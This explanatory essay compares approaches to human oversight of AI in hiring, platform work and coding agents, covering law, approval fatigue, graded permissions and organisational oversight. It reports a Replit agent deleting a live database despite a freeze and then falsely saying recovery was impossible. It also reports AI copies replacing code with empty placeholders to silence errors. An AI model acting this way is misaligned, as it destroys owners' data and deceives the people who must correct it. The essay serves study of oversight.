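Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent, but in both cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

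The word "solely" is difficult because an employer could try to escape the rule by having somebody click a button. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, under which a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

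The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. If courts reason the same way about hiring, a shortlist that simply follows the software's ranking will count as an automated decision even if a manager signs it. The 190 applicants whom nobody looked at would have an even stronger claim. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make the contract exception easier to use.

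Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers.

Britain has moved human involvement from before the decision to after it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows employers to make significant decisions automatically unless they rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. The employer must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. These rules do not apply if the decision had "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether it did must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

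American rules vary by state and city, and several do not require a human decision at all:

- Illinois has since January 2026 required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions, and prohibits uses with a discriminatory effect.
- New York City has since 2023 required notice and a yearly independent bias audit for certain hiring tools.
- California has since October 2025 applied its employment discrimination rules expressly to automated systems. Separate privacy rules will require notice, access to information and, in many cases, an opt-out or a human appeal from January 2027.
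- Colorado passed a law in 2024 that included an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but the legislature later abandoned its original start date of February 2026.

California's privacy rules define human involvement unusually precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This standard is close to decisive control. As in Britain, an employer that meets the standard is fully exempt from the rules on automated decisions.

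This gives companies a reason to add a person, as supporters of the view want, but also a reason to exaggerate what that person does. New York's law carries that risk because it covers a tool only if the score substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers largely judge that for themselves. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers in the city and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it did not apply to them. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all, and the scholar Ben Green argues that oversight rules can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

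### Decisions that only a human being may take

The clearest legal statement of the view is in the European Union's Platform Work Directive, under which any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to do the worker equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". The directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise the work of drivers and couriers through an app, but not employers in general.

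It also tries to ensure that a person really makes the decision. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or punish these people for overriding a system, a protection that the AI Act's oversight articles lack. A reviewer who fears for their job has less authority in practice than the rules suggest. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software makes or supports, and discuss it with a competent contact person. For the most serious decisions, platforms must give them written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If workers ask for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks.

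Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that may help explain why workers want this. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Even a temporary suspension costs a driver income. The survey relies on workers' own reports and cannot show how often a human manager would have made the same mistakes.

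Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so in time, according to Stawiska (2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the day before the deadline, and Haász (2026) points to Lithuania as the fourth. Couriers in the other member states generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company yet, because directives bind governments first, but the GDPR still protects them.

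### Two incidents with code

No comparable rule protects a company's own database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit and documenting the project on X. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

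An enforced approval step would probably have prevented this. Lemkin had already decided that nothing should change, but that decision existed only as an instruction to the agent. If the software had blocked destructive commands until he confirmed them, he would probably have noticed a request to delete live data during a freeze. However, approval works only if the request describes the command accurately. An agent that gave false information about recovery might also have described the deletion as routine maintenance, and Lemkin was relying on the agent to avoid writing the code by hand. Approving commands also would not have corrected the false report afterwards.

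Replit's remedy puts the live database out of the agent's reach. If an agent repeats the mistake, it cannot damage the live data, and nobody has to be watching to stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that planners could give self-driving cars a separate lane if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists.

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed parts of the report. It said that none of the incidents under discussion involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

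A senior engineer who knows the system might well catch a bad change that a junior colleague and an AI both missed. The sign-off also puts responsibility on somebody likely to understand the consequences, as the tracing condition requires. But the reviewer can only catch what is visible in the change. If the faulty advice leads an engineer to do something by hand, there may be no AI-assisted code to sign off. The reviewer may also have read the same outdated wiki.

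The rule also selects changes for review based on whether AI helped write them, regardless of how much damage they could do. When engineers use AI for nearly everything, "AI-assisted" covers a renamed variable as well as a rewrite of the payment system. Senior engineers would then have to read almost all the code their junior colleagues produce. Chen and Stratton found that review was already a bottleneck at firms that adopted coding agents, and a rule like this would lengthen the queue.

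### Approval fatigue and a narrower rule

The main objection to this view is that people who must approve everything stop examining what they approve, so requiring more approvals may reduce a company's control. Anthropic's test of permission prompts supports this objection, since testers who had already answered many prompts were less likely to refuse a dangerous command.

Defenders of this view reply that they have only ever asked for people to approve serious or irreversible actions, and that software can handle the rest under graded permissions. If a coding agent makes 300 requests overnight and only three would delete data or touch live payments, an engineer can consider those three carefully.

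This reply seems right but incomplete. In the same test, even the testers who saw the dangerous command early, before fatigue could have set in, let it through about five times in six, so making fewer requests is not enough. A useful request would have to specify what the action will destroy and whether a backup exists, and go to someone who knows enough to object. Asking about a whole plan instead of a single command may also help, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often.

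Somebody must also decide which actions are serious. For code, a company can do much of this in advance by listing types of action, such as deleting live data, moving money or sending messages outside the company. The list will miss some cases. For example, a change to the retry logic that looks harmless can charge customers twice. If the agent decides which of its actions need approval, people have already handed it a large part of the decision.

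Hiring is harder, because every rejection may be serious for the applicant. At five minutes each, the manager would need about 16 hours to read the 190 applications that the software left out. A strict defender of the view would have the employer pay for those hours or use software only to check formal requirements. A more lenient defender would let the software reject people and have a person reconsider a rejection if the applicant asks, as British law now allows. That is cheaper, but it helps only applicants who know that software rejected them and think it worth complaining.

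Under the Platform Work Directive, the type of decision determines whether a person must make it. Software may assign deliveries, but a person must decide to suspend a courier. This spares people thousands of small approvals a day. But the riders in the Bologna case lost work through their access to shifts, without anyone closing their accounts. Each lost shift would have looked too minor to need a person's approval, but together they could cost a rider a good part of their income.

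## The view that people should supervise AI and step in when needed

Many engineers and AI companies think people keep more control when they approve fewer actions. On this view, an AI agent acts by itself within set limits, while a person watches the work, reads the results and steps in when something goes wrong. The person supervises most actions (being "on the loop") and approves only a few in advance (being "in the loop").

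The first argument for this view is that people have limited attention. If the engineer at the payments company has an hour a day to check 300 overnight actions, each gets 12 seconds. If only the three most serious need approval, each gets 20 minutes. Waiting for approval also delays the work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

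Engineers who find permission prompts tedious also switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. If engineers evade a strict rule, it may protect a company less than a looser one they would follow. Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is an automated check that allows routine commands and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers had mostly approved.

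Supporters also appeal to track records. A company doesn't let new engineers change the live payment system on their first day, but after five years of good work it no longer checks everything they do. An AI agent's freedom could grow in the same way, task by task, as evidence builds that it does each one well.

### Graded permissions

The table applies four levels of permission to the payments service.

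| Level | What the agent may do | Example | What the engineer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read only | Look at code, logs and test results | Explain why retries fail | Judges the explanation |
| Propose | Prepare a change that has no effect until somebody accepts it | Open a pull request with new retry logic | Reviews and merges it |
| Act reversibly | Make changes that the team can undo | Rename variables and merge the result | Checks a sample and reverses mistakes |
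| Act irreversibly | Do things that nobody can undo | Delete customer records | Approves each action first, in most versions of the scheme |

A company sets the level of autonomy for each task rather than for an agent as a whole. The same agent might merge its own changes to variable names, only propose changes to the retry logic, and have no access to stored card numbers. Even read access can do harm if an agent that can read customer records can also send data outside the company.

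Undoing a change does not always undo its effects. For example, restoring the old retry logic does not refund customers the new version already charged twice. An action is reversible in practice only if somebody will notice a mistake and undo it before the damage becomes permanent. The team can make more actions reversible by changing the system around the agent. If the team tries new retry logic on 1% of payments first, a bad version will harm few customers before an alarm stops it.

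Before moving a task up a level, the team needs evidence of the agent's error rate on that task, and the amount of evidence needed depends on what an error costs. The reviewer in the earlier calculation catches half of all errors, wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs at $50 each and costs $10 per review. If an error costs $1,000, reviewing every output stops being worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below about 2.2%. To show that the rate is this low, the team can count consecutive correct outputs. If each output has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Once this falls below 5%, which takes roughly 3/*p* outputs, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below *p*.

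| Cost of an error | Error rate at which review stops paying | Correct outputs in a row needed | Time at 20 outputs a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 2.2% | 135 | 7 weeks |
| $10,000 | 0.22% | 1,360 | 16 months |
| $1 million | 0.0022% | 136,000 | 130 years |

An agent can be allowed to work without review within weeks where mistakes cost little, but no realistic record can justify letting it take million-dollar risks that way. Even if the reviewer caught only 5% of errors, the last row would still require 13 years. For such tasks the team has to limit the possible damage or keep requiring a person's approval. The 16 months in the middle row is also a problem, because the vendor will probably have replaced the model several times by then. A record includes only the mistakes that somebody finds, so the team needs to keep checking a random sample of the changes it no longer routinely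 reviews.

A task should return to closer supervision when the agent's past record no longer applies, for example because the vendor has changed the model or the company has added a new payment provider. A false report, such as the Replit agent's about the deleted database, should count against an agent more than an ordinary bug, because a team that learns of mistakes partly from the agent's own reports can't rely much on its record if it misreports.

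Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, arrived at a similar principle by interviewing 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecoms, banking, defence and aviation. They describe organisations on eight dimensions, each with five levels. These include how much authority agents have and how the organisation tests their work, contains mistakes and oversees them. They hypothesise that authority should match the other dimensions, because too much is dangerous and too little causes needless friction, so a higher level isn't better in itself. One interviewee, who designs driver-assistance systems, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, a target that would make little sense for an internal web page.

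The practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed expected people to move from being in the loop to being on the loop, where they supervise AI and step in when needed. One still described generative AI as "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant validation. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety and leave the hypothesis for later studies to test. Practitioners' expectations are also weak evidence of what will work.

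Coding tools already contain parts of this scheme. Cursor, an AI code editor, lets its agent run commands without further checks if they are on an approved list or confined to a sealed-off environment. An automated check examines most of the rest. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, but the agent can often find a safer route, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode. Anthropic's Claude Code returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

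### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence of how closely people supervise AI agents when they can choose. The researchers studied complete Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command, so the sample does not show how actions fit together, though it covers many uses. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and the researchers did not read it themselves.

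New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40% of sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does after an instruction before it stops. Anthropic concludes that people gradually stop approving each action and start monitoring the work instead.

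That is plausible, but the people who reach 750 sessions may have been keener on autonomy from the start. The median turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, which leaves little to monitor. The longest turns are more relevant to overnight work, and the top 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The figures for new users are dated because they come from a time when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started with the automated check instead.

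The agent often stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than people's interruptions as tasks got harder. In about a third of its stops (35%), it offered the user a choice between approaches. Developers can train models to pause in this way. If the questions come at the right time, supervisors don't have to notice every problem unaided.

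Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Only 0.8% of all tool calls appeared irreversible. At that average rate, 300 overnight actions would include two or three irreversible ones.

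A supervisor also has to know what to look for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

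Sessions went better when the person seemed to know the subject. Claude rated each person's expertise at the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script must enforce could count as an expert without being a programmer. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the person had achieved their goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

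Experts also got more done with each instruction, about twelve actions compared with five for novices. This supports giving an agent more freedom when its supervisor knows the field well, but the ratings may exaggerate the benefit. Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the person corrected the agent or the agent corrected the person, so a session that went badly could make someone look like a novice. The researchers compared only sessions with similar tasks, but this does not remove the problem.

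### Code that nobody reads in full

Two large rewrites in 2026 left supervisors with far more code than anyone could read closely. Developers download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, more than 22 million times a month. In May its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. At 500 lines an hour, reading the roughly one million new lines would have taken about 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

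Sumner relied on other checks. The first was a trial of the translation rules on three of Bun's 1,448 files. Then at least two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of work. They saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The new code then went through Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks. Bun's developers had written these tests in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed every test on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

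Sumner read a lot of the code, partly to check whether the AI reviewers were working properly. When some copies of Claude got rid of error messages by replacing functions with empty placeholders, Sumner gave the reviewers a new rule instead of repairing the code by hand. The problem stopped within hours.

Although the rewrite had been merged, most Bun users could still get the new version only as a preview in July. Claude Code had been running on it since June, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found signs of it in an ordinary Claude Code installation. Claude Code's users had become a very large test group, and few of them can have known it. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most were in code that looks the same in both languages but works differently, which a human reviewer can easily miss too. In one case, a line of code ran in debugging versions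 of Bun but was left out of release versions.

GitHub used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent, replacing it one piece at a time. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that this one took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 of AI use. Toub led the work and teammates reviewed it, but nobody read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub split the work into 128 pull requests and kept releasing new versions throughout. Each request averaged over 6,000 lines of new code, which is still a lot to review, but a fault should be easier to trace than if all the code had arrived at once.

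Tests can replace reading the code only if they would detect a fault. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code add-on that checks this. A person approves the plan before the rewrite begins. The add-on then compares the old and new programs on identical inputs, and Claude inserts defects to see whether the tests detect them.

A rewrite suits this kind of supervision unusually well because people can check the new program's results against the old one's. The engineer can't check the retry logic this way, since its old behaviour is what the engineer wants to change. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, warns that unsupervised agents in an old codebase may produce something that works but has the wrong design and brittle tests. The engineer could reduce this risk by writing down, before the agent starts, a few rules that must hold however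 the code is written, such as that no customer ever pays twice for the same order. If the engineer also writes the tests for these rules, the agent's misunderstandings can't end up in them.

### Whether people step in at the right moments

Anthropic's autonomy study found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, but it doesn't show that they do so at the right moments. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't include the times when somebody should have stepped in and didn't, and they don't measure how often people who do look notice an error. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more simply because they take on harder tasks.

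Sometimes nobody is watching the agent. OpenAI regularly sees its coding agent Codex work on one task for more than six hours, often while people sleep. An engineer who sleeps while the agent works is on the loop only in name. Supporters can reply that the levels are meant for this case, because stepping in can wait until morning if the team can then undo everything the agent is able to do overnight, including its effects beyond the code.

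Most of this evidence also comes from companies that sell agents. Anthropic profits if customers feel safe leaving Claude to work alone, and it used the autonomy study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Claude made the classifications in both usage studies. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic's comparison needs similar care because users chose their mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and because a model graded the harm. Willison agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of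 Anthropic's security claims.

Supporters can answer some of these objections. The classifications in the expertise study matched automatic records fairly well, with code changes recorded in over 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. Anthropic also disclosed that its figures overstate human involvement, even though this does not help its case. Approval has to pass the same test as supervision, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command.

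A company could also test its supervisors with planted errors and record whether they find each one before the damage would have become permanent. This is much easier for code than for hiring. Bad code may fail a test or set off an alarm, but when hiring software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the manager sees nothing unusual and could supervise the software for a year without getting a signal to step in.

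## The view that individual reviewers cannot carry the burden

A supervisor can't step in without a signal that something is wrong, and an engineer who has to approve 300 requests stops reading them. Some researchers think both arrangements fail because one person has to make up for a system's faults without the time or information to do it. On this view, the organisation has to provide most of the control by setting limits, testing the system and reviewing its results in aggregate (being "over the loop"), with the individual reviewer as one check among several.

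### Green's argument

The best-known version of this view comes from Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies. Some ban decisions that software makes alone, some insist that officials stay free to overrule it, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

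1. These policies let an agency use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what this oversight requires, such as recognising bad recommendations and correcting them.
3. Officials therefore approve faulty algorithms on the strength of a safeguard that does not work, and the public gets a false sense of security.
4. When an algorithm does harm, the agency and its vendor can blame the person who should have caught the error.

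Green's example of blame-shifting is a case from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a facial-recognition match and then blamed the investigators. He would reduce the accountability of people in that position but not remove it.

This view depends mostly on the claim that people cannot do the job. The experiments on reliance partly support that claim, since people who judged hotel reviews barely distinguished good advice from bad. But those experiments show what people do under particular conditions, so they don't establish what people can do. Even a weak reviewer may be worth having if each error does enough harm.

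A more modest version of Green's argument holds despite this objection. Even if some reviewers catch errors, an agency that has never measured how many they catch should not treat its reviewers as the reason an algorithm is safe to use.

Green would therefore require an agency to justify giving an algorithm a role in a decision before using it. The justification would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency proposes human oversight as a safeguard, it would also need empirical evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. The agency would bear the burden of proof before anyone is affected, whereas at present critics usually have to show that a system does harm.

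For the shortlist, the employer would have to show in advance that the software ranks people with foreign qualifications fairly. To cite the manager as a safeguard, the employer would also have to show that managers with ten minutes per shortlist notice the software's mistakes. Few employers could produce such evidence today without running a trial.

This rule holds new tools to a stricter standard than existing practices. Managers who hire without software also make biased decisions, and nobody asks them for proof before they start. Delaying a better tool also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Green also wrote about governments, whose citizens have a claim to decide how officials treat them. He thinks much of the argument extends to companies, but a private employer has no electorate. The nearest equivalents are a regulator, a works council or an internal review board,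 and an internal board may report to the executive who bought the software.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can hold the human operator of an automated system responsible for a failure over which the operator had only limited control. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

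One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But a pipe that helped start the accident had been causing problems for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

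The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two fairly junior pilots who had mostly flown aircraft that need more monitoring than manual flying. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model.

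Elish argues that the rules had determined in advance who would be blamed, though she doesn't claim that these operators made no mistakes. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. Elish therefore thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, since nobody has to set out to blame the operator.

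Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Technicians had triggered the fault by entering commands quickly, but the display showed that the machine had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. The accidents came to light slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the machine had clearly failed to work as designed. A moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident is sudden and public and the technology has worked as designed.

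By those criteria, the engineer is in more danger than the manager. If the overnight change charges thousands of customers twice, the failure will be obvious by lunchtime and the engineer's name will be on the merge. The agent will have done its job, which is to propose code for a person to check. Unfair rejections tend to surface slowly, through complaints or an audit, which leaves more time for someone to examine the software. But a few famous accidents and their press coverage can't show how often this happens, and Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

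### The user as overseer

AI agents give ordinary users the duties of an operator. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi trace these duties to three traditions. In aviation, a person prevents accidents; in weapons policy, a person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, a person gives feedback that trains the system. Someone who uses a coding agent may now do all three jobs while trying to finish their own work. They also want the result, which gives them a reason to approve it.

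An agent produces more than anyone can follow. To supervise it properly, the user would have to keep track of its plan, its written reasoning, the tools it chooses, the instructions it gives them, and any messages between its components. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are usually reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error, which is when a reviewer is needed.

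Mitchell and colleagues sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Part of this is Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they no longer use. The newer part concerns training. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next user less likely to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer measures approval and approval doesn't match correctness.

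The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it potential and don't document a case. They suggest looking for it by checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. That check could catch an agent adapting within a session, but to find the effect in training, a developer would have to compare successive models, ideally with reviewers who had time to check the work properly.

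Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that the effects on people's thinking are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference is real, but some of the evidence they cite is weak, including a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often could also be a sign of adaptation.

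Mitchell and colleagues only partly agree that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem, though several of their own proposals are tools. They argue that explanations take attention, which long sessions wear out, and that people may trust an AI more because it explains itself, even when the explanation is wrong. No interface can make up for a reviewer being tired in the sixth hour of a session or not knowing the subject.

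The remaining view is that oversight will become obsolete once developers have aligned AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that the usual method, training on people's preferences, is limited by the weaknesses of the people who give them. Their reply is a good argument against dropping oversight altogether, but it is less persuasive against handing particular checks to software. Anthropic's automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands that its paid testers had let through, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement.

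### Dividing the work of oversight

If one person can't do all of this, the organisation has to divide the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for this, which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so somebody has to assign it, train people for it and give them a place in the organisation. An employer can't assume that whoever uses the software is also overseeing it.

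The framework separates a *task layer* from an *oversight layer*. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, any people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who watch the task layer and intervene, along with their own tools and rules. One person can have a role in both. For example, the manager chooses whom to interview and also watches for bad scores.

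Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into at least three kinds. *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or the way people use it. *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. One of their worked examples is hiring software that scores recorded video interviews. It transcribes poor audio badly, especially when the applicant's first language isn't English, and this can lower the applicant's score. Adapted to the shortlist, the division of work might look like this:

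| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The hiring manager | Individual scores, with a warning when the software has had trouble reading an application | Ignore the score, judge the applicant independently and report the problem |
| Systemic | A technician | Scores and rejections across many vacancies, compared by group | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
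| Compliance | A compliance officer | Problems that the manager or the technician reports | Decide whether they amount to unfair treatment, stop the scoring and propose a remedy |

The technician can see patterns across shortlists that the manager can't. Suppose that 40 of the 200 applicants have foreign qualifications and are as good as the rest. A fair shortlist of ten would include two of them on average, but about one shortlist in ten would include none by chance. A manager who sees one such shortlist has no reason to be suspicious, but a technician who sees three in a row does, because chance would produce that only about once in a thousand times. The technician still has to find out whether the software is at fault, since the applicants may differ in some relevant way. The technician's monitoring is also the only kind of oversight in the table that routinely covers the 190 people whom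 the manager never sees.

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they name three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

- *Handover* means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The manager reads an application that the software could not process.
- *Error detection* means that a person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. The manager spots a low score that rests on a misread diploma.
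- *Synergy* means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This requires the manager to leave good scores alone as well as correct bad ones.

In the earlier invented example, the manager corrected some of the software's errors but did slightly worse overall than the software alone, which is error detection without synergy. An employer should therefore say which of the three it expects. If it only needs someone to take over when the software breaks down, it has little reason to make a manager check every score.

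Dividing the work creates its own problems. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The distinction between formal and real authority applies to these overseers too. A compliance officer who sees only what a technician reports, and a technician who sees only what the vendor's dashboard displays, may have no more real control than the manager. The template helped its developers notice gaps in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but they have not tested whether organisations that use it cause less harm.

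### Measures for the people who still review

Even when work is divided well, some people will spend part of their day checking what an AI has done. An employer can make this checking more or less feasible, and the evidence differs between the measures it could take.

The simplest measure is to protect time for review. Hindi (2025), in the University of Michigan notice *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting output quickly. An engineering team could count review as planned work and stop measuring productivity by merged changes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, which suggests that teams must set aside more time for them. Their finding does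 not show how many more errors a reviewer finds with an extra ten minutes.

Planted errors show whether reviewers use the time well. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test was in effect one planted error per tester, and it revealed the decline in attention over a session. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure attention, but not that they improve it. Mitchell and colleagues do suggest that reviewers who miss one could be given a break, a change of task or more training.

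Judging individuals this way takes many planted errors. If a reviewer finds five out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. Finding fifty out of a hundred narrows the range to 40% to 60%. A team would do better to pool its results. Pooling also makes it harder for an employer to use the scores in performance reviews, a danger that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that a measure loses its value once people work towards it, and reviewers might simply learn what planted errors look like.

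Overrides are easy to record, since most software can log them already, but the records are ambiguous. The earlier reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this reviewer overrides 6.8% of all outputs. That rate falls to 4.4% if the AI improves to 95%, but it also falls to 4.4% if the AI stays the same and the reviewer tires and catches only 26% of its errors. Planting errors can distinguish the two cases, because an alert reviewer will still find half of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest recording the length of reviews as well, since people who take less time over more complex work have probably stopped reading it.

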